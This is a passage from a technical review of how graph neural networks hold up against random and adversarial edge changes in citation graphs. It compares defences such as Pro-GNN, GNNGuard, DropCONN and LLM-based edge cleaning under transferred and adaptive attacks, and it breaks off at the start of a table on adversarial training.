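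Learned repair lost the least accuracy when the noise consisted of added edges. On Citeseer, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points with 90% more edges, while the plain GCN's fell by 9.4. On Pubmed, its accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 67.4% however the edges were changed, but it was nine points below the plain GCN on the unaltered graph, so a small loss isn't enough to recommend a method. Learned repair probably made little use of Pubmed's original edges.

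On Pubmed, Kipf and Welling's edge-free network scored 71.4%, more than any GCN variant in the table with 90% added edges. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different sets of labelled nodes. The graph still helped on Cora, where even the plain GCN scored 67.9%, compared with 55.1% using words alone.

### Added edges compared with missing edges

In Goel and Kanniainen's tests, the plain GCN lost 8.7 points on Cora-ML, 6.5 on Pubmed and 5.2 on Citeseer when 50% more edges were added. When 50% were deleted, it lost 6.6, 3.4 and 4.0 points. On Cora the losses were practically equal, at 7.3 points for additions and 7.2 for deletions. Random additions were thus at least as harmful as deletions on all four graphs.

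A simple model explains part of the difference. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025), in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, analyse a random graph with two classes, in which two nodes of the same class have a link with probability $p$ and two nodes of different classes with probability $q$. After a layer averages over neighbours, the expected difference between the classes is proportional to

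$$\frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

Deleting a random half of the edges halves both $p$ and $q$, which leaves this ratio unchanged. Adding random edges raises $p$ and $q$ by the same amount, so the numerator stays the same and the denominator grows. Suppose 80% of a node's neighbours share its class, which gives a ratio of 0.6. Adding half as many random edges as the node already has lowers the ratio to 0.6/1.5, or 0.4.

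Deleting edges instead leaves nodes with fewer neighbours, so each average depends more on chance, and some nodes lose all their links. If the neighbours' features were independent, deleting half the edges in this example would do about as much harm as adding half as many random ones, or more. Real neighbours partly repeat the same information, and a node always keeps its own features, which may be why deletion often does less harm in practice.

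Removing random edges should reduce accuracy least on dense graphs. In *Graph Hopfield Networks* (2026), removing half the edges of Amazon Photo, a product graph much denser than Cora, lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 89.7% to 89.1%.

Pruning can help against added edges, but it can't restore missing ones and may delete some of those that remain. When half of Cora's edges were deleted, adding new edges with TAGR recovered 2.5 of the 7.2 points that the plain GCN had lost.

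Jiang and colleagues also show that which edges to delete depends on the graph. They prove that, for a fixed classifier in their model, raising $p$ and lowering $q$ reduces the chance of error on a homophilous graph, while the opposite change reduces it on a heterophilous one. On Chameleon, which is heterophilous, deleting same-label edges from the test graph improved accuracy. Their method, GrapHoST, trains a network on labelled nodes to predict whether an edge joins two nodes of the same class. It then removes edges predicted to join different classes if the test graph is homophilous, or the same class if it is heterophilous, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

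### Noise that arrives after training

Random errors may be in the data when a model is trained, or they may appear later, for instance when a data feed fails. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the later kind in *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning*. They trained their models normally, then added or removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the edges for testing.

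Their own method, DSAL, leaves the edges as they are. It trains one network to compress and reconstruct the node features without using the graph, and then keeps the GNN's intermediate representations close to that network's output. The features are meant to provide a stable reference when the edges are unreliable.

The table compares the effect of 50% noise on Citeseer in the two studies.

| When the noise arrives | Model | Accuracy without noise | Loss with 50% added | Loss with 50% removed |
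|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (Goel and Kanniainen) | GCN | 65.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| After training (Yan and colleagues) | GCN | 58.9 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| After training (Yan and colleagues) | GAT | 60.8 | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| After training (Yan and colleagues) | DSAL | 67.8 | 10.5 | 2.8 |

Adding random edges after training lowered a GCN's accuracy twice as much as adding them before training, while removing edges after training lowered it about half as much as removing them before. Added edges may do more harm after training because a model trained on a clean graph has learned to rely on each node's neighbours and can't adjust when random ones appear. Missing edges may do more harm before training because they deprive the model of information it needs to learn good weights, which a trained model already has.

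The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different data splits and training settings. Yan and colleagues' baselines are also weak and unstable. Their GCN averaged 58.9% on Citeseer, compared with 71.3% for the tuned GCN in *OpenGSL*, and had a standard deviation of nearly 16 points. A proper test would be to train one model on the clean graph and another on the noisy graph, then run both on the same noisy test graph.

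DSAL was the most accurate model at every noise level, but this doesn't show that it resists noise better. With 50% more edges, DSAL and the GCN both lost 10.5 points, so DSAL's lead stayed at 8.9 points. On Cornell, a small heterophilous graph of web pages, DSAL lost 9.0 points with 50% more edges and 7.4 with half the edges removed. Results varied by a similar amount between runs, so those figures can't show which kind of noise was worse.

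Other evidence supports the finding that trained models tolerate missing edges well. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve methods on clean graphs, froze them and removed up to half of the edges. With half the edges removed, GAT lost 1.5 points on average over four graphs. DeepWalk and Node2vec, which use the graph structure but not node features, lost 9.6 and 9.8 points. Node features evidently make up for many of the missing edges.

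DropEdge should work best in this setting because it trains a model on graphs with missing edges. Lee and colleagues found that it makes predictions less sensitive to missing edges. But neither Yan and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested it, and a GAT loses only 1.5 points without a defence, which leaves little room for improvement.

A learned pruner such as PTDNet is a more natural choice for edges added after training, since it can still filter the test graph. But it would have learned its rule from a clean graph, with few random links to learn from. Luo and colleagues' test on Cora doesn't show whether the rule would still work, because the test nodes and their edges are part of the training graph.

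### From random noise to chosen edges

Random-noise tests estimate a method's average performance over many possible errors. This average is the right measure for faulty record matching or lost data if the real errors are about as random as the simulated ones, but it reveals very little about worst-case performance.

Suppose that, for one paper in Cora, only ten of the roughly 2,700 possible new neighbours would change the model's prediction. If 20,000 random edges are added to the graph, the paper gains about 15 neighbours, and the chance that they include any of those ten is about 5%. The model would look safe in about 95% of these noisy graphs, but an attacker who found one of the ten could change the prediction by adding a single edge. Chen, Li and colleagues found at least one such edge for 79.6% of Cora's nodes.

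Testing on more random graphs makes the estimated average more precise, but it doesn't search for the most harmful edges. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks designed against a particular model from their benchmark.

Random links are also unusually easy for a filter to recognise. Two papers chosen at random often have few words in common, so a method that compares features can pick out many of the bad edges. An attacker can instead link the target to papers that share words with it, as can be done against Jaccard-GCN, and a filter that removes thousands of random links may keep the attacker's few.

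## Attacks built against an undefended model

Most of the published evidence that changing the edges protects a GNN comes from one kind of test:

1. Researchers train a plain GCN, or a simplified version of one, on the clean graph.
2. They run an attack such as Metattack, which searches for the edge changes that harm this model most within a budget.
3. They write the changes into the graph and train every method on the result, defended and undefended alike.
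4. They compare the methods' accuracy on the test nodes.

A transferred attack is computed against an undefended model and then applied to a defended one. The attack is complete before any defence runs, so the defence can't influence which edges are changed. Such attacks harm a plain GCN far more than random noise does. When Jin and colleagues changed 25% of Cora's edges with Metattack, a GCN's accuracy fell by 36 points. In Goel and Kanniainen's tests, adding 90% more edges at random lowered a GCN's accuracy by 12 points.

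### What Metattack does to a graph

Pro-GNN's low-rank and smoothness terms target changes that Jin and colleagues found in attacked graphs: higher rank, larger singular values and links between nodes with different features. Removing planted edges from an attacked graph also lowered its rank faster than removing genuine ones.

Sparsity, which Pro-GNN also enforces, is a weaker sign of an attack. The experiments use the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, so 0.16% of all pairs are linked. Even if an attacker with a 25% budget made only additions, that share would rise to just 0.21%.

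The traces Metattack leaves describe edges on average, so they can't show whether any single edge is genuine. Metattack has no mechanism for avoiding these traces, because a plain GCN doesn't check rank or similarity.

### Pro-GNN's results

Jin and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes, validated on another 10% and tested on the rest, averaging results over ten runs. The table shows accuracy on Cora.

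| Edges changed | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | Pro-GNN without smoothness | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 69.7 |

Pro-GNN is no better than the GCN on the clean graph, but its lead grows from 6 points at a 5% attack budget to 22 points at 25%. Jaccard-GCN helps at every budget, while SVD-GCN, which was designed to counter Nettack, helps much less. On Citeseer, however, both simpler defences scored below the undefended GCN at a 20% budget.

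Metattack left the papers' words alone in these tests, so a network that ignores edges should be equally accurate at every budget. Jin and colleagues ran one for comparison with the graphs at 25%:

| Graph | No edges | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.1 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 69.0 |
| Pubmed | 84.1 | 75.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.8 |
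| Polblogs | 51.8 | 49.2 | – | 48.7 | 63.2 (without smoothness) |

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN never beat the network without edges, so at this budget ignoring the graph would have worked at least as well. Pro-GNN beat it on all four graphs, so it still extracted useful information from badly damaged graphs. On Pubmed, however, its lead is under three points, and its nearly constant accuracy, 87.3% with no attack and 86.8% at 25%, is probably due in large part to the features. The Pubmed attack was also an approximation of Metattack, chosen to save memory and time.

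Polblogs has no features, so all of Pro-GNN's gain there must come from the structure. At a 5% attack budget, Pro-GNN scored 93.3%, compared with 89.1% for SVD-GCN and 73.1% for the GCN. The low-rank approach evidently works well against a light attack on a graph with two clear communities.

The ablations suggest that different terms matter at different attack budgets. On Cora at 10%, including the low-rank term with a well-chosen weight raised accuracy by more than 10%, which would put the version without it at about 72% or less, close to a plain GCN. Removing the smoothness term lowered accuracy by only one point at that budget but by 13 points at 25%, where Pro-GNN without the term did worse than a network that uses no edges. Under heavy attack on Cora, Pro-GNN therefore depends on the papers' words to identify unreliable links.

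The version that cleaned the graph before training the classifier scored 73.7% at a 5% attack rate, below even the plain GCN, and 70.6% at 25%, slightly above the full method. Cleaning without guidance from the classifier probably removed useful edges, which were still plentiful in the lightly attacked graph.

Pro-GNN also did better than the other methods in most tests with Nettack, which attacks one node at a time. These attacks were fairly weak, making at most five changes to each target. The targets all had more than ten links, so Nettack's original budget of degree plus two would have allowed at least thirteen changes.

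### A benchmark with more methods

Li and colleagues ran Metattack on three graphs for their benchmark, GSLB. They added SimPGCN, a defence designed to preserve the similarity of node features, and four more structure-learning methods. Of these four, STABLE is also a defence, while IDGL, GRCN and SUBLIME are more general-purpose.

| Graph | Edges changed | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SimPGCN | IDGL | GRCN | Pro-GNN | STABLE | SUBLIME |
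|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0% | 83.7 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Cora | 10% | 74.4 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 72.6 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| Cora | 20% | 62.0 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 61.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| Citeseer | 0% | 76.6 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 71.9 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 69.0 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
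| Citeseer | 20% | 57.5 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Polblogs | 0% | 95.6 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Polblogs | 10% | 71.8 | 71.9 | 70.1 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 89.9 | 93.6 |
| Polblogs | 20% | 68.2 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.4 | 92.6 |

STABLE and SUBLIME, the two methods that learn the graph without labels, are clearly the best at 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that this advantage comes from avoiding an unreliable training signal. Feature similarity can't be the whole explanation, because SUBLIME lost less than three points on Polblogs, which has no features to compare. Jaccard-GCN scored about the same as the plain GCN there.

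Li and colleagues also conclude that most structure-learning methods resist these attacks better than defences such as Jaccard-GCN and SimPGCN. At 20%, this is true on Polblogs, but on Cora and Citeseer only STABLE and SUBLIME beat both defences.

Pro-GNN's results are the surprise. At 20% it was no better than the undefended GCN on Cora or Citeseer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, ran the same attack, which gives three sets of results for Cora at this budget:

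| Experiments | GCN | Pro-GNN | STABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 59.6 | 73.3 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 62.0 | 61.1 | 76.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57.4 | 76.1 | 78.7 |

The attack did similar damage to the GCN each time, so a stronger attack can't explain Pro-GNN's low score in the benchmark. Pro-GNN's settings are a more likely cause. It has four weights to tune, and too much emphasis on sparsity or smoothness greatly lowers its accuracy. A user setting those weights on a new graph might get either result.

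### Random dropping as a defence

DropEdge was a remedy for overfitting, but the idea of training on thinned graphs also appealed to people working on attacks. Chen, Li and Wu (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks via Dropping Graph Connections*, argue that dropping every edge with the same probability isn't enough, because over many epochs the model still learns from all the planted edges. Their method, DropCONN, keeps the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ with a probability proportional to

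$$\frac{d_i\,d_j}{d_i+d_j}\;S_{ij},$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the nodes' degrees and $S_{ij}$ is their Jaccard similarity. An edge between two papers with no words in common never appears. At equal similarity, an edge between two nodes with ten links each is five times as likely to survive as one between two nodes with two links each. The reasoning is that attackers get the most from poorly connected nodes, so edges there deserve more suspicion. Those nodes also have the fewest genuine links to spare, which may be part of the reason why DropCONN was slightly less accurate than a GCN on clean data (80.5% against 81.5% on Cora).

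DropCONN also samples at test time, running the trained GCN on many thinned graphs and averaging the predictions. The table illustrates why this matters using the earlier example of a +1 node with three good neighbours and five planted ones, whose average has the wrong sign. It replaces the random number of surviving neighbours with its expected value.

| Graph used for the prediction | Good neighbours | Planted neighbours | Average |
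|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph, as in DropEdge | 3 | 5 | −0.11 |
| Half of all edges kept at random | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| Half of good and a tenth of planted edges kept | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

A scheme that drops edges in training but uses the full graph at test time leaves every planted edge in place for prediction. Sampling edges uniformly at test time helps only because it gives more weight to the node's own value. A large improvement requires a sampler that can distinguish planted edges from original ones.

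The experiments broadly agree. Chen and colleagues poisoned Cora and Citeseer with Nettack, Metattack and random edges, and compared DropCONN with several methods, including plain DropEdge at a rate of 0.5. With five Nettack changes per target, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 81.5% to 40.8%. DropCONN's lead over the GCN on Cora never exceeded 6.9 points, so it scored at most 47.7% under this attack. It beat every other method by at least 0.9 points, so DropEdge, the joint best method on the clean graph at 82.8%, lost at least 36 points and scored 46.8% or less.

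Removing either part of DropCONN made it worse. Without feature similarity, it lost an average of 2.7 points under Nettack on Cora. A version that used the full graph at test time did about as well as DropCONN against one or two changes, but fell behind as the number of changes grew. The complete method is still a weak defence. Kipf and Welling's network without edges scored 55.1% on Cora, more than DropCONN under five changes, although the two results came from different test papers and Nettack can also alter words.

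### Fewer but more varied neighbours

*Informative Graph Structure Learning* proposes InGSL to address a different problem in structure learning, redundant edges. Methods that link each node to its most similar nodes need many edges to do well. GRCN, for instance, was most accurate on Cora after adding 36 times as many edges as the original graph had. Many of these add little new information, because nodes that all resemble one target also resemble each other. If 20 neighbours each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the target, their average similarity to one another must be at least 0.8.

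InGSL is an add-on for such methods. It multiplies each candidate edge's similarity by a learned score that depends on the representations of both its nodes, and keeps the edge if the product passes a threshold. An extra loss term trains the node representations from this smaller graph to match those from the dense one. The score should therefore favour neighbours that contribute something the others don't.

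InGSL, using GRCN as the base and removing half the learned edges, was more accurate than full GRCN at every Metattack budget from 0 to 25% on both Cora and Citeseer. It also beat a version of GRCN that kept only the most similar half of the learned edges. Its advantage grew with the budget, and the pattern was the same with random edge additions or removals.

InGSL has no mechanism for detecting planted edges, though. The loss rewards the small graph for preserving what the dense graph contains, including any damage, and the representations behind both graphs come from a GNN that ran on the attacked edges. The gain more likely comes from using a varied set of neighbours, which gives less weight to any one group of misleading nodes. The attack test used only GRCN as a base, so it doesn't show whether InGSL would improve the strongest methods. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, GRCN fell well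 behind STABLE and SUBLIME under heavy attack on Cora.

### Language models that read both papers

Jaccard-GCN compares lists of words. A large language model can read two abstracts and judge whether a citation between them makes sense. Zhang and colleagues built their method, LLM4RGNN, on this idea:

1. They attacked a graph of recent papers with Metattack, Nettack and a third attack, and collected the planted edges along with genuine ones.
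2. They gave GPT-4 the texts at both ends of each edge and asked for a short analysis and a relevance score from 1 to 6. They kept only the answers that fitted the truth, with low scores for planted edges and high scores for genuine ones.
3. They trained a much smaller model, such as Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. Asking GPT-4 about every pair of papers in Pubmed would have cost an estimated \$9.72 million.
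4. On a new graph, the small model scores every existing edge, and the method deletes those with low scores.
5. A still smaller network learns from these scores to suggest missing edges, up to a fixed number per node.

The cleaned graph then goes to an ordinary GNN. The table shows accuracy with a GCN when Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

| Graph | GCN | STABLE | LLM4RGNN | LLM4RGNN without attack |
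|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.4 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 84.1 |
| Pubmed | 52.1 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 34.0 | 58.2 | 69.2 | 68.2 |

On ogbn-arxiv, the method did slightly better with the attack than without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the edges added by the attack give the final network clear examples of bad links to learn from. On Pubmed, HANG-quad, which uses a more robust GNN architecture instead of cleaning the graph, did just as well at 84.9%.

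The comparison favours LLM4RGNN in two ways. It uses the full text, which the older defences don't use, and it was trained on edges planted by Metattack and Nettack, the attacks used in most of the tests. The second advantage can't explain all of its success, because the method also worked against DICE, a simpler attack that was not in its training data. DICE deletes links within classes and adds links between them. When it changed 40% of Cora's edges, the GCN scored 71.6% and LLM4RGNN 79.5%.

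Using a language model only to produce better node features leaves GNNs vulnerable to attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Cora and Pubmed, GNNs with such features lost an average of 23.1% of their accuracy under Metattack, compared with 35.5% for a plain GCN.

Those features can serve to clean the graph, however. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, simply deleted edges whose ends had dissimilar language-model features. With features from TAPE, a method in which GPT-3.5 explains each text and a smaller model turns the result into numbers, a GCN's accuracy changed as follows:

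| Graph and attack | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack | 81.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Pubmed, Metattack | 93.1 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| Tape-arxiv23, Metattack | 74.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 |
| Tape-arxiv23, DICE | 74.5 | 67.1 | 74.7 |

The cleaning did not help on Cora, but on the other two graphs it raised accuracy above the level without an attack. This suggests that it also removed ordinary citations between papers on different topics. The right similarity threshold depends on the graph's homophily, which a user may not know.

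Cora and Pubmed are old enough that language models' training data probably included information about them, including their labels. Tape-arxiv23 is a citation graph released after many of these models, so the gains on it are harder to attribute to memorisation.

An attacker can also mislead a cleaner that reads text by altering the text. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased the papers' sentences as well as changing the edges with Metattack, accuracy on Pubmed with another set of features fell from 84.7% to 77.1%. That test didn't include the cleaning step, but the step compares the same kind of features that the paraphrasing disturbed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) addresses this by having a language model correct the node features before a second step cleans the edges. The combination reduced Metattack's damage on Cora, Citeseer and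 Pubmed, and adding GNNGuard reduced it further. These results are for language models that take a graph as input, so they don't carry over directly to a GCN.

### Attackers who do not know the defence

Transferred attacks represent one realistic opponent. Ma and colleagues point out that the links, texts and topics of a citation network are public, while the owner of a classifier may keep it secret. An attacker who knows the data but not the classifier could well attack a standard GCN and hope that the damage carries over. The tests are harsh in one respect, since they give the attacker the whole graph, and attackers who see only part of it usually do less harm.

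Failure under these conditions is strong evidence against a defence, because a better-informed attacker could do at least as much damage. Success is weaker evidence, because the attack may have used its whole budget on edges that the defence removes. Suppose an attacker may add 100 edges to a citation graph, and the 100 that hurt a plain GCN most would lower its accuracy by 20 points. If all of them join papers without a word in common, Jaccard-GCN deletes every one and the test shows almost no loss. Another 100 edges, between papers that share a few words, might have survived the cleaning and lowered accuracy by 15 points, but the attack would not include them because they do less damage to the plain GCN.

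The choice of attack makes this worse. Jin and colleagues designed Pro-GNN around the traces that Metattack leaves, then relied heavily on Metattack to test it. SVD-GCN's weak results against attacks other than Nettack suggest that a defence can fit one attack closely without resisting others. Testing on several transferred attacks helps a little, but if none of them was designed to counter the defence, they may all leave traces that the defence can remove.

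Zhang and colleagues tested a somewhat better-informed attacker on Pubmed, allowing only planted edges that their own fine-tuned model rated 4 or higher, so that the cleaning step would keep them. LLM4RGNN still improved accuracy with 5% and 10% of the edges changed, and they argue that edges between related papers do less harm. A stronger attacker would not only get past the filter but also search for the edges that most damage the GNN after the method has filtered the graph and added its own links. Mujkanovic and colleagues built this kind of attack against several older defences.

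## Attacks built against the defence itself

An adaptive attacker fully knows the defence and can use its whole perturbation budget on changes that get past it. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published GNN defences and found that hardly any of their developers had tested against such an attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues then attacked seven of the defences themselves.

### Seven defences in four settings

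Before running any experiments, they sorted the 49 defences by method and usually chose the most cited one of each kind. Four of the seven chosen remove, add or reweight edges: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard. Among the other three, RGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain features. GRAND blanks out the features of random nodes during training and rewards the model for making the same predictions anyway. Soft-Median-GDC spreads each node's links over a wider neighbourhood, then replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median.

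The tests used Citeseer and Cora ML. This version of Cora ML has 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, the same numbers as the part of Cora that Jin and colleagues used for Pro-GNN. The researchers drew five random splits of each graph, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They ran poisoning and evasion attacks, both global and local. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all links. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 links, and could make up to twice as many changes as the target had links.

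For each budget, they kept the attack that did the most damage. For comparison, they also ran attacks computed against an ordinary GCN, as most earlier papers had done. The global version of this comparison used the most damaging of several such attacks, so it was probably a harsher test than the usual transferred attack.

Many defences did poorly with the settings their inventors recommended. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore searched for settings that kept accuracy on the clean graph and improved resistance to their own attacks. They tuned the GCN in the same way. Tuning against known attacks favoured the defences, since a real defender wouldn't know which attack to tune against. It improved most of the defences, though not GNNGuard.

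### Scoring a defence against a network without edges

Accuracy at a single budget can mislead, because one defence may do better under light attack and another under heavy attack. For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the area

$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b)-a\big)\,db,$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy left after the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a$ is the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. The area stops at $b_0$, the budget at which $c(b)$ falls to $a$. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to throw the graph away. They scale the result so that 0% means no better than the edge-free network and 100% means perfect accuracy.

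Suppose the edge-free network is 60% accurate. One defence starts at 84% on the clean graph and falls linearly to 60% when the attacker changes 8% of the edges. Another starts at 80% and falls linearly to 60% when the attacker changes 12%. The areas between these lines and the 60% baseline are ½ × 24 × 8 = 96 and ½ × 20 × 12 = 120, so the second defence scores 25% higher despite its lower accuracy on the clean graph.

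Local attacks defeated almost every target within the maximum budget, so there the score is simply the area under the whole curve.

### What happened to the defences

Adaptive attacks lowered the scores by an average of 40% in relative terms, compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the rest did about as well. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and it was smaller than originally reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML.

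Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked SVD-GCN in two global tests on Cora ML, changing 2.5% of the edges before training in one and 5% after training in the other. Accuracy fell to 24% in one of these tests and 9% in the other, while random guessing among the seven topics would get about 14%. SVD-GCN keeps a graph's strongest patterns, and the successful attacks changed those patterns, mostly by linking nodes that already had many links. Entezari and colleagues' own attack on SVD-GCN, LowBlow, had shown a much milder weakness. Some effective attacks on a plain GCN also altered the strong patterns, which undermines the assumption behind low-rank cleaning methods, including Pro-GNN.

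Breaking Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour in a first trial. The attacks got past its filter by linking papers that had different labels but shared some words.

Pro-GNN took far more work to defeat. Early attacks succeeded only when Pro-GNN started training from the same random weights as the attacker's copy. Later attacks worked from other starting weights too, so stopping after the early attempts could have made Pro-GNN seem robust. The graphs that defeated Pro-GNN were also unusually effective against other defences.

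GNNGuard blocked some harmful edges. Successful attacks on it joined nodes with very similar features. These nodes belonged to different classes less often than in attacks on a GCN, and the attackers deleted more genuine edges, which GNNGuard can't restore. The researchers tested the version in Zhang and Zitnik's public code, which switches off the learned pruning step and removes edges whose similarity is below a fixed threshold of 0.1. The version described in the paper might do somewhat better.

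Models with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to have higher robustness scores, whereas in image classification the two often conflict. This is partly because of how the score is built, since its curve starts at the clean accuracy. The pattern is still useful evidence that these defences did not sacrifice accuracy for security.

### Why a published filter can be avoided

Several defences filter edges using a property that researchers had found in the edges planted by a single attack, often Nettack. Once the filter is public, an attacker can restrict the attack to edges that would pass it.

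Many possible edges usually pass the filter. Cora ML has about 3.1 million pairs of papers with no link between them. A filter that rejected 99% of these pairs would still leave about 31,000, and an attacker who may change 5% of the edges needs only 253. The filter protects the model only if no selection from the remaining pairs does much harm.

A stricter filter leaves the attacker fewer options, but it also deletes more genuine edges. An attacker can also try to evade extra terms in the training loss, such as Pro-GNN's, by looking for edges that those terms hardly penalise.

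Some filters may still help despite this argument, because the attacker may have to choose less harmful edges to get past them. GNNGuard seems to have helped somewhat in this way. The remaining protection has to be measured separately for each defence.

### Attackers who know less

Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and Mujkanovic and colleagues themselves say that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* says this assumption is often unrealistic and instead gives the attacker the training data and labels but not the model. The table shows how often the most successful of seven attacks, by changing a single edge, caused the model to misclassify a node it had previously classified correctly.

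| Graph and time of attack | GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, after training | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Cora, before training | 33.5% | 10.3% |
| Citeseer, after training | 34.5% | 4.7% |
| Citeseer, before training | 36.4% | 6.0% |

GNNGuard is clearly useful against this weaker attacker. The benchmark includes a version of one attack aimed directly at the defended models, but this made only a marginal difference. It leaves out attacks tailored to each defence's mechanism. The work on Pro-GNN suggests that this tailoring matters, because a general-purpose attack can fail for technical reasons even when harmful edges still exist.

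Keeping the choice of defence secret is unreliable protection, because an attacker may not need to know the exact defence. When Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred their attacks from one defence to another, the attack tailored to each defence was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases, but for many defences an attack built for another model was nearly as strong.

They published the attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences. *GPromptShield* (2026), which uses the collection, reports that it contains about 2,700 graphs. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust in the worst case. Passing is much weaker evidence, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed without the graphs made specifically to attack it.

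### Small graphs and missing methods

Cora ML and Citeseer are small, and most of the seven defences could not run on much larger graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran one test on ogbn-arxiv, a graph of about 170,000 papers, using a defence similar to Jaccard-GCN that compares features by cosine similarity. This defence gave some protection against a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a plain GCN against an adaptive one. The result suggests that the problem isn't confined to small graphs, but the test used only one random seed.

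The largest local budgets allow twice as many changes as a node has links. They are also open to criticism, because they can reward what Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call over-robustness. Stopping the global score at the edge-free network's accuracy limits the influence of extreme budgets, but it doesn't limit how many changes fall on one node.

The choice of defences is a more important gap for learned sparsification. NeuralSparse and PTDNet were among the 49 defences surveyed but not among the seven chosen, and DropEdge wasn't in the survey. The survey groups PTDNet with RGCN and NeuralSparse with GRAND, but the methods in each pair work so differently that results for one are weak evidence about the other.

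These defences are still likely to be vulnerable to attacks built against them. NeuralSparse and PTDNet score edges with a trained network, and an attacker who has that network can check in advance which edges it would keep. DropEdge has no filter to avoid, but it loses a lot of accuracy under transferred Nettack attacks, so it is unlikely to give strong protection.

Finally, an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a better attack may lower that bound. Researchers have spent years refining attacks on the GCN but far less time on attacks against each defence, so comparisons with the GCN may still overstate how much the defences help.

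### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training accepts that some planted edges will get through and trains the classifier to cope with them. At each step, an algorithm attacks the current model, and the model then trains on the attacked graph:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\;\sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal B(G)$ contains every graph the attacker could make from the clean graph $G$ within the budget, $f_\theta(\tilde G)_i$ is the prediction for labelled node $i$ on the attacked graph, and $y_i$ is the node's correct label. Unlike the opponent in ADEdgeDrop, this attacker changes the graph itself.

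Earlier studies had reported modest gains from this approach. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler et al., 2023) found a flaw in how they measured those gains. The studies were transductive, so the test nodes and their clean edges were available during training, but the attack came afterwards. A defence could therefore be perfectly robust by storing the clean graph and using it in place of the attacked one, without learning anything that carries over to new nodes.

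The flaw affected the results of earlier studies, which usually combined adversarial training with self-training. In self-training, one model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those labels. The first model had seen the clean graph, so its labels passed information about that graph to the second. On Cora, self-training alone accounted for most of the gain in robustness, and adversarial training alone could make a GCN less robust. When Gosch, Geisler and colleagues combined the two with GPRGNN, its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attack because the model had memorised which label went with each paper's words and no longer depended on the edges.

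They therefore repeated the experiments inductively, keeping the test nodes out of the training graph. They also limited how many links could change at each node, on most graphs to half the node's links. Without such a limit, a global attack can rewire whole neighbourhoods, and in one small example a model trained against such an attack learned to almost ignore the graph. The table shows accuracy before and after an adaptive attack on 25% of the edges, under both limits.

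| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN with adversarial training |
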